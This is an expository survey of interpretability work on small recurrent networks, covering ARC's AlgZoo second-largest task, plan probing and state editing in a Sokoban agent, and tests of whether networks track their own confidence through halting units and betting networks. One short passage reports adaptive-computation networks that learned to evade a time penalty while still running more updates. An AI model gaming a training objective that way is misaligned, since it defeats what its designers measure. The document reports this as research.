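| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Sums and recall | Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers; the number 1 to 5 steps back | None |
| Summary of the whole sequence | Running total | Maximum, minimum, most frequent number |
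| Structure of the whole sequence | None | Balanced parentheses, palindromes |

Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the hidden states were close to a grid of whole numbers, but noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. The search for an exact formula then failed, although a person could still see the rule. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number, the network used continuous quantities, so there was no grid to find.

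The success rate of about half applies to favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks did not learn perfectly, and looked for the smallest network that could do each remaining task. A network trained for another purpose will usually be larger than necessary and make some mistakes.

### Two tests of a full explanation

A full explanation of a network that is right 95 per cent of the time should also account for the other 5 per cent. Perfect accuracy is therefore an unsuitable standard for such a network, though it is a convenient one for a program. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases for such explanations. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has most closely studied a task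 in which a recurrent network reads a sequence of numbers and reports the position of the second-largest.

These networks use ReLU units without bias terms. A network with d units that reads n numbers has d input weights, d² recurrent weights and nd output weights, and its answer is the position with the highest output. ARC treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of the network's accuracy, which researchers deduce from the weights instead of measuring on examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways.

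A mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy passes the practical test if it is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random inputs, and its error shrinks as the number of runs grows. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. If the network has 16 units and reads ten numbers, those runs take about 29 million multiplications. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made, for example, by adding noise to the weights.

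Surprise accounting is stricter. It measures, in bits, how much of the network's performance remains a coincidence after the explanation. A check that had one chance in two of succeeding adds 1 bit, and a check that had one chance in 2,048 adds 11. If the true accuracy is still surprising given the estimate, that surprise is added to the total. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how improbable its performance would be without training.

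### The smallest network, step by step

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two units and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right, and its working fits in a few lines. After the first number, the units hold

a = ReLU(x₀) and b = ReLU(−x₀)

One of them is always zero, and a − b equals x₀. After the second number, they hold

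a′ = ReLU(x₁ − a + b) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

b′ = ReLU(−x₁ + a − b) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The output for the first position is a′ − b′, and the output for the second is b′ − a′. With inputs of 0.5 and −1.2, the units hold 0.5 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 1.7 after the second. The outputs are −1.7 and +1.7, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy values. The difference between its two outputs is

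Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which units are on. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges around the origin. In four of them, ARC could show that Δ has the right sign by checking which coefficient is larger. The line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, runs through the other two. There the network is accurate only if the coefficients are almost equal, and training had matched them to about one part in 2,048.

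The error rate follows from this mismatch. It tilts the network's decision line away from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian in total. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the network should be wrong with a probability of

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise, so the estimate easily passes the practical test.

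ARC's surprise accounting for these checks totals 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent weights, 4 for the four comparisons between coefficients, and 11 for each of the two close matches. ARC considers this total a plausible match for the optimisation that training performed and is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding.

### From 32 parameters to 432

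Checking every wedge works only in tiny networks, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The next network has four units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between its regions to reduce the number of checks. The estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one.

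The network with 16 units reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC traced some of its units. Units 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that keeps track of the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative), and unit 7 compares each new number with that maximum. With slightly rounded weights, they behave like this:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Units 2 + 4 (largest so far) | Unit 7 (shortfall) |
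|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Units 1 and 6 make similar comparisons, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. This helps identify the second-largest number, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. But it needs 22 units, so the trained network, which has 16, cannot be a copy of it.

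Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. The rounding in the analysis also introduces errors that grow as the units become more complex. ARC therefore has a good description of five units but has not matched sampling at estimating the network's accuracy. It has set this as an open challenge and says that a solution would be a major research breakthrough.

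Others have added observations since January 2026. In notes on the 432-parameter network, Keane reports that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero. It also seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Disabling almost any unit sharply reduces accuracy, which suggests that the network uses all of them, although disabling a unit can exaggerate its role. Keane describes the account as incomplete, and it does not yet include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

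ARC has made more progress on feedforward networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to estimate such a network's average output by passing an approximate probability distribution through its layers, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it also has access to the network's training history.

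The method relies on random weights, and training creates the kind of structure it ignores. ARC's *Competing with sampling* discusses progress on trained two-layer networks, but these are not recurrent either. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described the AlgZoo networks as uninterpreted and presented an estimate that matches sampling as the target.

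### Looking for a monitor in the remainder

An extracted automaton keeps only the distinctions that affect the chosen outputs, so it can easily lose a monitor signal. In the parity unit, the automaton keeps the sign of h and discards its size. Suppose the network also has a close-call detector, which delays the answer when noise pushes h near zero. If researchers record only the final answers, the automaton merges states where the detector is on with states where it is off. If they extract the automaton from runs without noise, the detector may never switch on.

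The automata of Omlin and Giles show why this matters for Level 3, a performance estimate. This estimate would have to track when the network is likely to be wrong, but the best automata reproduced almost none of the network's errors. A near-perfect automaton is therefore weak evidence that a network has no monitor. Whatever the automaton leaves unexplained is not evidence of a monitor, since most of it may be noise or detail that the network never uses.

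The 432-parameter network is unlikely to contain a monitor, despite its large remainder. It outputs one answer after ten numbers and has no way to delay, check or withhold it, so a doubt signal would have no suitable behaviour to change. ARC's analysis explains unit 4 as part of the memory for the maximum so far, though it might look like a surprise signal because it rises whenever a number exceeds that maximum.

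In a network that can delay or decline, researchers should count those responses as outputs and include noisy runs in the extraction. They can then test for anything the automaton still leaves out by swapping the network's state mid-run for another that the automaton represents as the same state. If the automaton is complete, the swap will not change the network's behavior. If replacing +0.957 with +0.05 in the parity network makes it delay its answer, the automaton has left out something the network uses, and the researchers know where to look for it.

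## Reading and editing a plan: the Sokoban network

Researchers have worked out much of how a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban, although ARC's 432-parameter network still has no complete explanation. The larger network is also a better place to look for a monitor signal, because it can delay a decision. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, and its plan tends to be poor when it does.

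### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player moves boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez and colleagues designed the agent, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. In 2019 they found that it solved more levels if it had time to process the board before its first move, which they took as a sign of planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version of this agent for two billion moves. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. The training was "model-free", meaning it included no model of the game's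 rules and no planning procedure. The trained agent solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels and 77 per cent of medium-difficulty ones.

The network has three LSTM layers, each with 32 hidden channels and 32 cell channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, so the whole state contains 19,200 numbers. Each layer computes a square's new values mainly from the 3-by-3 block of squares around it, using the same small sets of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. For every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, with the third layer feeding back into the first. It then carries its state over to the next move. A final feedforward part turns the last layer's state into a choice of up, down, left or right. This part holds about 0.8 million parameters, and the rest of the network holds fewer than half a million.

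### Probing for a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set out a three-step procedure. The steps are to probe the state for information that a plan would need, watch how this information develops, and edit it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. The team applied the procedure to an agent with the same architecture, which they had trained separately for 250 million moves.

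The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of directions attached to squares. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The researchers got the training labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did. Each of the simplest probes read the 32 cell values at one square in one layer and chose between five answers, so it had only 160 weights.

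A probe might succeed by solving part of the puzzle itself. To check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's state, and these did much worse. Probes that could also read the state at surrounding squares did barely better than those that read only one, so most of the information about each square is at the matching position in the state.

When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Holding the agent still for five steps gave it 15 more passes through its layers, and the arrows then matched its later moves better.

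Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels. Their box-direction probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also found a readable plan in a feedforward network with 3.07 million parameters, where a probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with 80 per cent accuracy, so a long plan is not evidence of recurrence. However, the feedforward network computed its plan from scratch for every picture, and the plan did not improve over successive moves as it did in the recurrent agent.

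### Editing the state

A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the state values. The weights for an answer define a direction in the state, and adding that direction to the state raises the answer's score. Bush and colleagues did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it had the same choice when pushing a box. They added the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the first step of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

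| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random direction | 32% | 31% | 4% |

In most cases, random directions worked about a third of the time, so a 56 per cent success rate is less impressive than it looks. The third-layer results are much more convincing.

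These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on 24,000 cases from standard hard levels, and used a more precise edit. If h is the state, p is the probe's list of weights and α is the score they want, the new state is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

This is the smallest change that raises the score to α. Suppose h = (1, 0.5) and p = (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 1. To raise it to 3, the formula adds 2p and gives h′ = (2.2, 2.1). Adding p once would raise the score only to 2.

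The researchers scored each probe's predictions of the future by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. They compared this score with how often an edit based on the probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86% | 49% |
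| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72% | 7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74% | 6% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54% | 5% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on either almost always failed. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe has found something the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues count a plan as "causally represented" only if a simple model can read it from the state and changing the state alters the agent's behaviour as that model predicts.

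An edit can fail even if the information it targets affects the network's behaviour. Edits seemed to fail when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose from 49 to 82.5 per cent. They also changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually replaced a bad plan with a better one. The same kind of compensation can hide the effect of removing a unit.

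### Path channels

Most of the plan can be read without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 hidden channels of the 2024 agent by eye and found that many of them showed its future moves. If a channel for "box right" is active at a square, the agent will probably push a box right from there.

| Group | Channels | What they show |
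|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined | 29 | Two or more of these directions together |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly the targets |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To test whether they store the plan, the researchers cleared what a channel had carried over from earlier moves and recomputed its value from the previous picture of the board alone. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

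Editing these channels directly also succeeded more often than editing along the probes' directions. For box movements, the success rates were 86.3 and 82.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. For the agent's own movements, they were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Edits to the next-action channels succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, but those channels only pass on the next move, so these edits show control of the output rather than the plan.

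Taufeeque and colleagues say the difference arose because the probes had also given weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. Suppose two channels always hold the same value, but only the first affects the next move. A probe that gives both a weight of 1 predicts perfectly. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 4 adds 2 to each channel, so half of the change goes into a channel that the network doesn't use. Training rewards a probe for predicting well, and the unused channel predicts the move as well as the first one does.

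Some path channels represent roughly the next ten moves, and others represent later moves. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Until the first box has passed, the short-term channel for its direction keeps a gate closed in the short-term channel for the second direction. The gate then opens, and the second move passes from its long-term channel into the short-term one. Here the network's state controls when it uses stored information, which fits Level 2, gated control.

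However, the gates and cells of an LSTM may not do the jobs their names suggest. When the researchers replaced the forget gate with its average value, performance fell by less than 3 per cent. Doing the same to the cell state at the start of each move reduced performance by 21 per cent, and doing it to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. This network therefore carries its plan mainly in the hidden state rather than the cell state.

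### How the network builds and prunes a path

Positions in the path channels correspond to squares on the board, so the kernels between these channels are fairly easy to interpret. Some respond to boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Others extend a path by one square each time the network applies them, either forward from a box or backward from a target.

Imagine a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. To reach the target, the agent must push the box right from squares 1 to 6. In an idealised version of the network, the "box right" channel fills up as follows:

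| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | |
| After one pass | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two passes | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

Working from both ends takes two passes, whereas working forward from the box alone would take five. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels are weaker, so the network normally continues a path in a straight line where possible.

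The extension kernels would carry a path past the target, but the channels and inputs that mark targets, boxes and walls add negative values that stop it from spreading. At a wall, the total can become strongly negative. The same kernels then carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the path and allowing another route to grow from an earlier junction. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They made the same kind of edit in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had been about to collapse. The edit prevented the collapse in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term channels, whose negative values also have other uses.

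When two routes compete, short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

The shorter route usually wins this competition, but only because it joins up first. To show this, the researchers started the network with parts of two routes already in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, so that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The agent took the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the agent took the shorter one.

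The account also predicts how to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where activity fades as it travels along a path. The original agent could solve one kind of zigzag level only up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more agents they trained from different starting weights, and most of these agents also had the competition between directions. Their explanation does not cover how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels appear to matter little for solving levels, but the clearing test affected only what they carried over from earlier moves, so it could have missed a signal that the network recomputes at every move.

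### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every move. The board is the same at the end of the cycle as at the beginning, so a feedforward network that always chose its highest-scoring move would repeat the cycle forever. The recurrent agent can leave the cycle because its internal state has changed, which is a clear example of Level 1, state feedback.

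Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles in medium-difficulty levels, and most of these cycles began within the first five moves. They proposed that training had taught the agent to pace to gain time for planning. To test this on hard levels, they matched each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another run where the agent was not pacing.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
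| Probe's F1 score at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Rise in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The plan is thus clearly worse when the agent starts to pace, and it improves about 60 per cent faster while the agent is pacing. The faster improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a poor plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched the steps by time, not by plan quality.

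When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start of each level, about 75 per cent of its early cycles disappeared. In another test, they replaced a cycle the agent was about to begin with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had after the original cycle. Standing still often works as well as walking in a circle for the same time, so the walking itself is evidently not what helps.

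They also trained new agents that could choose to do nothing. When the penalty for this action was lower, the agents used it more, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed about the same. This supports the idea that most pacing is a learned way of delaying rather than an accident. The experiments with forced waiting suggest that some of it, perhaps a quarter, has another cause.

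### Does the agent know that its plan is poor?

The agent paces when its plan is poor and acts when the plan is better. A performance estimate could explain this behaviour, but so could several simpler mechanisms. Pacing alone is therefore not enough for Level 3, which requires a monitor signal inside the network.

Forcing the agent to wait removes most early cycles without changing the board, which is evidence against the agent responding only to how difficult the board looks. The agent's plans are also worse during cycles than at the same point in other runs, which we wouldn't expect if it paced for a fixed time at the start of every level. However, both results would fit an agent that paced for longer on boards that looked difficult.

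More plausibly, pacing is a direct response to an unfinished plan. The path channels determine the next move. If no route to a target is complete, the signals for pushing a box may be too weak to decide that move, and the agent may follow the strongest of the weak signals for walking. Its direction changes as the plan changes, and it ends up where it began. Training could favour this arrangement because it delays irreversible pushes, even if the network never computes how good its plan is.

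In one of the 2024 experiments, the agent faced a level with two equally good routes. It took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. When the researchers edited its state to favour one route, it followed that route without turning back. Switching between two plans is therefore enough to explain this cycle.

The probes for pacing and value were inconclusive. The pacing probe predicted from the network's state whether the agent was in a cycle, with an F1 score of 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for a probe that always answers yes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not represent this. Even if they are right, a network could track the quality of its plan without representing that the agent is in a cycle.

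The value probes try to recover the network's second output, an estimate of the reward still to come. Training uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but the network does not use it to choose moves during play or feed it back into its state. A probe that read the whole board explained between 97.7 and 99.7 per cent of the estimate's variation, and one that read only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well. The researchers think these probes were in effect counting the squares the agent planned to step on, since the number of remaining moves largely determines the reward. They looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none.

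A count of planned squares could still be useful for monitoring. The architecture feeds a mixture of each channel's average and maximum over the board back into the next step, so a rough summary of the whole plan is available at every square. If this summary affected when the agent delays, it would be a candidate monitor signal. But a long plan can be good for a difficult level or bad for an easy one, so the summary would also have to track whether the plan was likely to work.

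The strength of activity in the path channels is another candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a value function because it rises along promising routes and falls along blocked ones. But raising it at a square mainly makes the agent move in that direction. It is part of the decision itself, like the evidence in a first-order account of confidence. No experiment here shows that the network also uses it to decide whether to wait.

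If the agent has a separate monitor, researchers should be able to change it without changing the path channels. Raising the monitor's doubt signal should make the agent pace despite a good plan, and suppressing it should make the agent push boxes despite a poor one. If pacing is instead a direct response to the plan, only changes to the path channels should have these effects. The unlabelled channels and the board-wide averages are good places to start looking for a monitor.

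Any monitor of the plan's quality would have to be unreliable. The agent solved some levels only after being forced to wait six steps. Without the wait, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in these levels, where an accurate estimate of the plan's quality would have made it delay. These failures weaken the case for a monitor but do not rule one out.

The evidence therefore supports Levels 1 and 2 well. The network also behaves in ways that would fit Level 3, but nobody has located the signal. Later work on path channels gives a reason not to treat the failed probes as final. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. A year later, they found both by examining the channels and kernels directly.

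### Why this network was tractable

This network's state has the same layout as the board, so researchers could see that a channel meant "push right from here" by laying it over a picture of the level, after correcting for a shift of a square or two. The network also applies the same kernels at every square, so an explanation of one square largely explains the rest. It has 96 hidden channels, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

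The plan was also unusually easy to check, because each prediction about a box refers to a specific place on the board and the agent's later moves make it true or false. A doubt signal would be harder to check because it has no natural location there, and a probe trained on the agent's failures might only detect difficult levels rather than the agent's doubt.

Even here, it is harder to find what a network uses than what a probe can predict. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent but no web access, and asked them whether it formed plans. Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the teams recovered 75.8 per cent of them on average. The teams did best on the probing results, had more trouble using their findings to edit the agent's plan, and did not discover that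 it plans from both ends.

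## Testing whether a network tracks its own confidence and progress

The Sokoban agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, but nobody has found a signal inside it that tracks how good the plan is. To place a network at Level 3, researchers have to find such a signal and show that it carries information the input does not give and changes what the network does. Most experiments have looked for a signal of confidence, because researchers can compare it with whether each answer was right.

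### Scoring confidence

Psychologists call a decision about the world a type-1 decision, and a judgement of whether that decision was correct a type-2 judgement. A common score for type-2 judgements is the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

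Suppose a network gives ten answers. The four wrong ones have confidences of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Comparing each of the six right answers with all four gives:

| Confidence in a right answer | Points out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |

The total is 20 of 24, so the AUROC is 0.83. The name comes from another way to calculate it, as the area under a curve. For example, four of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones are above a threshold of 0.65. Plotting these two shares against each other for every threshold gives the curve, and the area under it is again 0.83.

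Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all leaves the score unchanged. Researchers can therefore score signals inside a network the same way, such as the activity of a single unit, even though these signals are rarely probabilities.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80 per cent of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8. If the network above had given 0.6 to all ten answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because six of them are right, but its AUROC would have been 0.5.

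Good scores on both measures don't show that a network monitors itself. Suppose a network answers 95 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones correctly, and the test has equal numbers of each. A separate program that has no access to the network's internal states, but can classify questions as easy or hard, could report a confidence of 0.95 for every easy question and 0.60 for every hard one. Its reports would be perfectly calibrated and have a type-2 AUROC of 0.75.

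The program gives every hard question the same confidence, so its AUROC falls to 0.5 if we score those questions alone. Researchers can therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each level of difficulty. For a stricter test, they can apply the information condition by repeating one input with noise inside the network and checking whether the AUROC is still reliably above 0.5.

### Networks that learn when to stop

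A network that can vary how long it works on an input has a behaviour that a progress signal could control. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that can update its state several times before moving on to the next input. After each update, a "halting unit" computes a value between 0 and 1 from the state. The network adds up these values and stops updating when the sum reaches 0.99.

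With halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the sum goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.1, so the network stops after three updates. Its output is the average of the outputs at the three steps, weighted by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The last weight is 0.6 rather than 0.7 so that the weights sum to 1.

Without a limit, such a network tends to work for as long as possible, because this puts off its errors. Graves therefore adds a time penalty to the training loss:

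total loss = prediction loss + τ(N + R)

Here N is the number of updates and R is the last weight, so N + R is 3.6 in the example. The constant τ sets how heavily time is penalized, and the results depended heavily on it.

Graves tested networks on a version of parity in which they received all 64 positions at once, with between 1 and 64 of them filled. Networks without extra updates were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, while those with a τ of 0.03 or less had an average error below 5 per cent. In the more successful networks, the number of updates rose roughly in line with the number of filled positions. On an addition task, the most efficient networks used about one more update for each extra digit.

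These networks may have tracked their progress and stopped when they had finished, but a timer would produce the same stopping times. The number of filled positions is visible from the first update, so a network could use it to set a timer and stop when the timer ran out, without checking how far the calculation had got.

To tell whether a network stops because of its progress or because of a timer, researchers would have to disturb the partial result midway and leave any timer alone. They could push the stored result to an ambiguous value between "even" and "odd". If the network then takes extra updates, its halting unit responds to progress, but if it stops on schedule, a timer is more likely. Flipping the result from "even" to "odd" would not work because the new value would look as normal as the old one. Swapping in the whole state from another run would also fail because it would replace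 the timer too.

In Graves's experiment with text, a network that predicted the next character of Wikipedia articles took more updates at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. It took no extra updates on ID numbers, although its predictions there were very uncertain. The halting unit therefore behaved more like an estimate of whether further updates would help than a simple measure of uncertainty, but the network may just have learned which kinds of text benefit from more updates.

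The halting values can also be misleading, because a high value does not always mean that the network is almost finished. When Graves penalised the expected number of updates instead, networks learned to keep the penalty low while still running more updates. They produced a halting value just below the threshold at the first update, then zeros until the last update. They also made the final output so large that it dominated the average despite its small weight.

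Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treat the halting value λₙ as the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

The values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 now give probabilities of 10, 27 and 44 per cent for stopping at the first three steps, which leaves 19 per cent for later ones. The network's answer is its output at the step where it stops, not an average. Training penalises stopping probabilities that differ from a pattern the researchers choose, rather than penalising time directly. When they chose a pattern with an average of ten steps, networks trained on parity still settled at about three.

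In another test, Banino and colleagues trained networks on parity with up to 48 filled positions and tested them on 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance. PonderNet's average number of steps rose from about three to about five. It had never seen these inputs, so it cannot have memorised how many steps each one takes. However, a rule that adds steps as the number of filled positions increases would also carry over to these inputs.

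PonderNet picks its stopping step at random, so two runs on the same input can stop at different steps even though their states were identical until one of them stopped. Researchers should therefore compare the halting probabilities, not the stopping steps.

### Halting gates in looped transformers

A looped transformer also needs a rule for how many times to repeat its layers. Some models use a fixed number, such as the language models in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which run each layer exactly twice. Others have a halting gate like PonderNet's. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out that such a gate determines when the model stops during use, and that its probabilities also determine how much an error after each loop counts during training. The probabilities therefore influence which intermediate states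 become useful.

Popescu and colleagues separated the two effects with small models that evaluated arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, using at most six loops. They trained some models with a gate and others with a fixed weight for each loop, the same for every expression. After training the fixed-weight models, they added a simple rule that stops the model when the margin, the gap between the scores of its two most likely answers, is large enough. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach each level of accuracy when training favoured early loops.

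| Stopping method | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, then margin rule | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The gates tended to stop later on expressions with more operations, so they had learned something about difficulty. But extra loops helped less than they should have because the gated models had worse intermediate answers. To find the cause, the researchers froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates stopped early and accurately on a model trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the original gate on a model trained with one. The problem therefore lay mainly in the states that joint training had produced, not in the gate's ability to read them.

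A halting gate meets the effect condition by design, because its value stops the computation. It is less clear whether it meets the information condition. The number of operations is visible in the expression, so a gate that detects only difficulty would also stop later on longer expressions. A better test would use expressions with the same number of operations and measure whether the gate's value after two loops separates those the model has already solved from those it has not.

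The margin, by contrast, comes from the model's current answer, so it can reflect how the calculation is going. But the researchers added the stopping rule after training, so the margin may have no effect on what the model itself does. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compares seven ways to calculate confidence from the same final activations of a model that recognises digits. As with a probe, a measure may predict the network's errors well even if the network doesn't use it.

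The gate in Ouro, a family of looped language models, comes closer to an explicit progress signal. Ouro's developers first trained the gate together with the model, then froze the model and trained the gate to predict whether one more loop would reduce the error. Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple rules based on the model's confidence or on how much its state was still changing. They tested two model sizes on six sets of questions and picked the best simple rule for each of the 12 combinations. The simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three.

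Many of these differences were small, so the gate and the simple rules were about equally good. Good stopping decisions are therefore weak evidence that a network does anything more elaborate than check whether its answer has settled. The gate can still count as a monitor signal, because Level 3 does not require a signal that is hard to calculate.

### Networks that bet on another network's answers

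Cleeremans and colleagues used a separate network to judge whether a digit network was right. The digit network had 7 inputs (one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch), 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The betting network took the 100 hidden values as input, passed them through its own 100 hidden units, and placed a high or low bet. They trained it to bet high when the digit network was right and low when it was wrong. They averaged the results of ten such networks over 200 passes through the digits.

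At first the betting network mostly bet low, which was usually correct because the digit network was usually wrong. Its bets then got worse, falling to chance around the 40th pass, when the digit network was right about half the time. After that, the betting network began to bet high more often, and its bets improved again.

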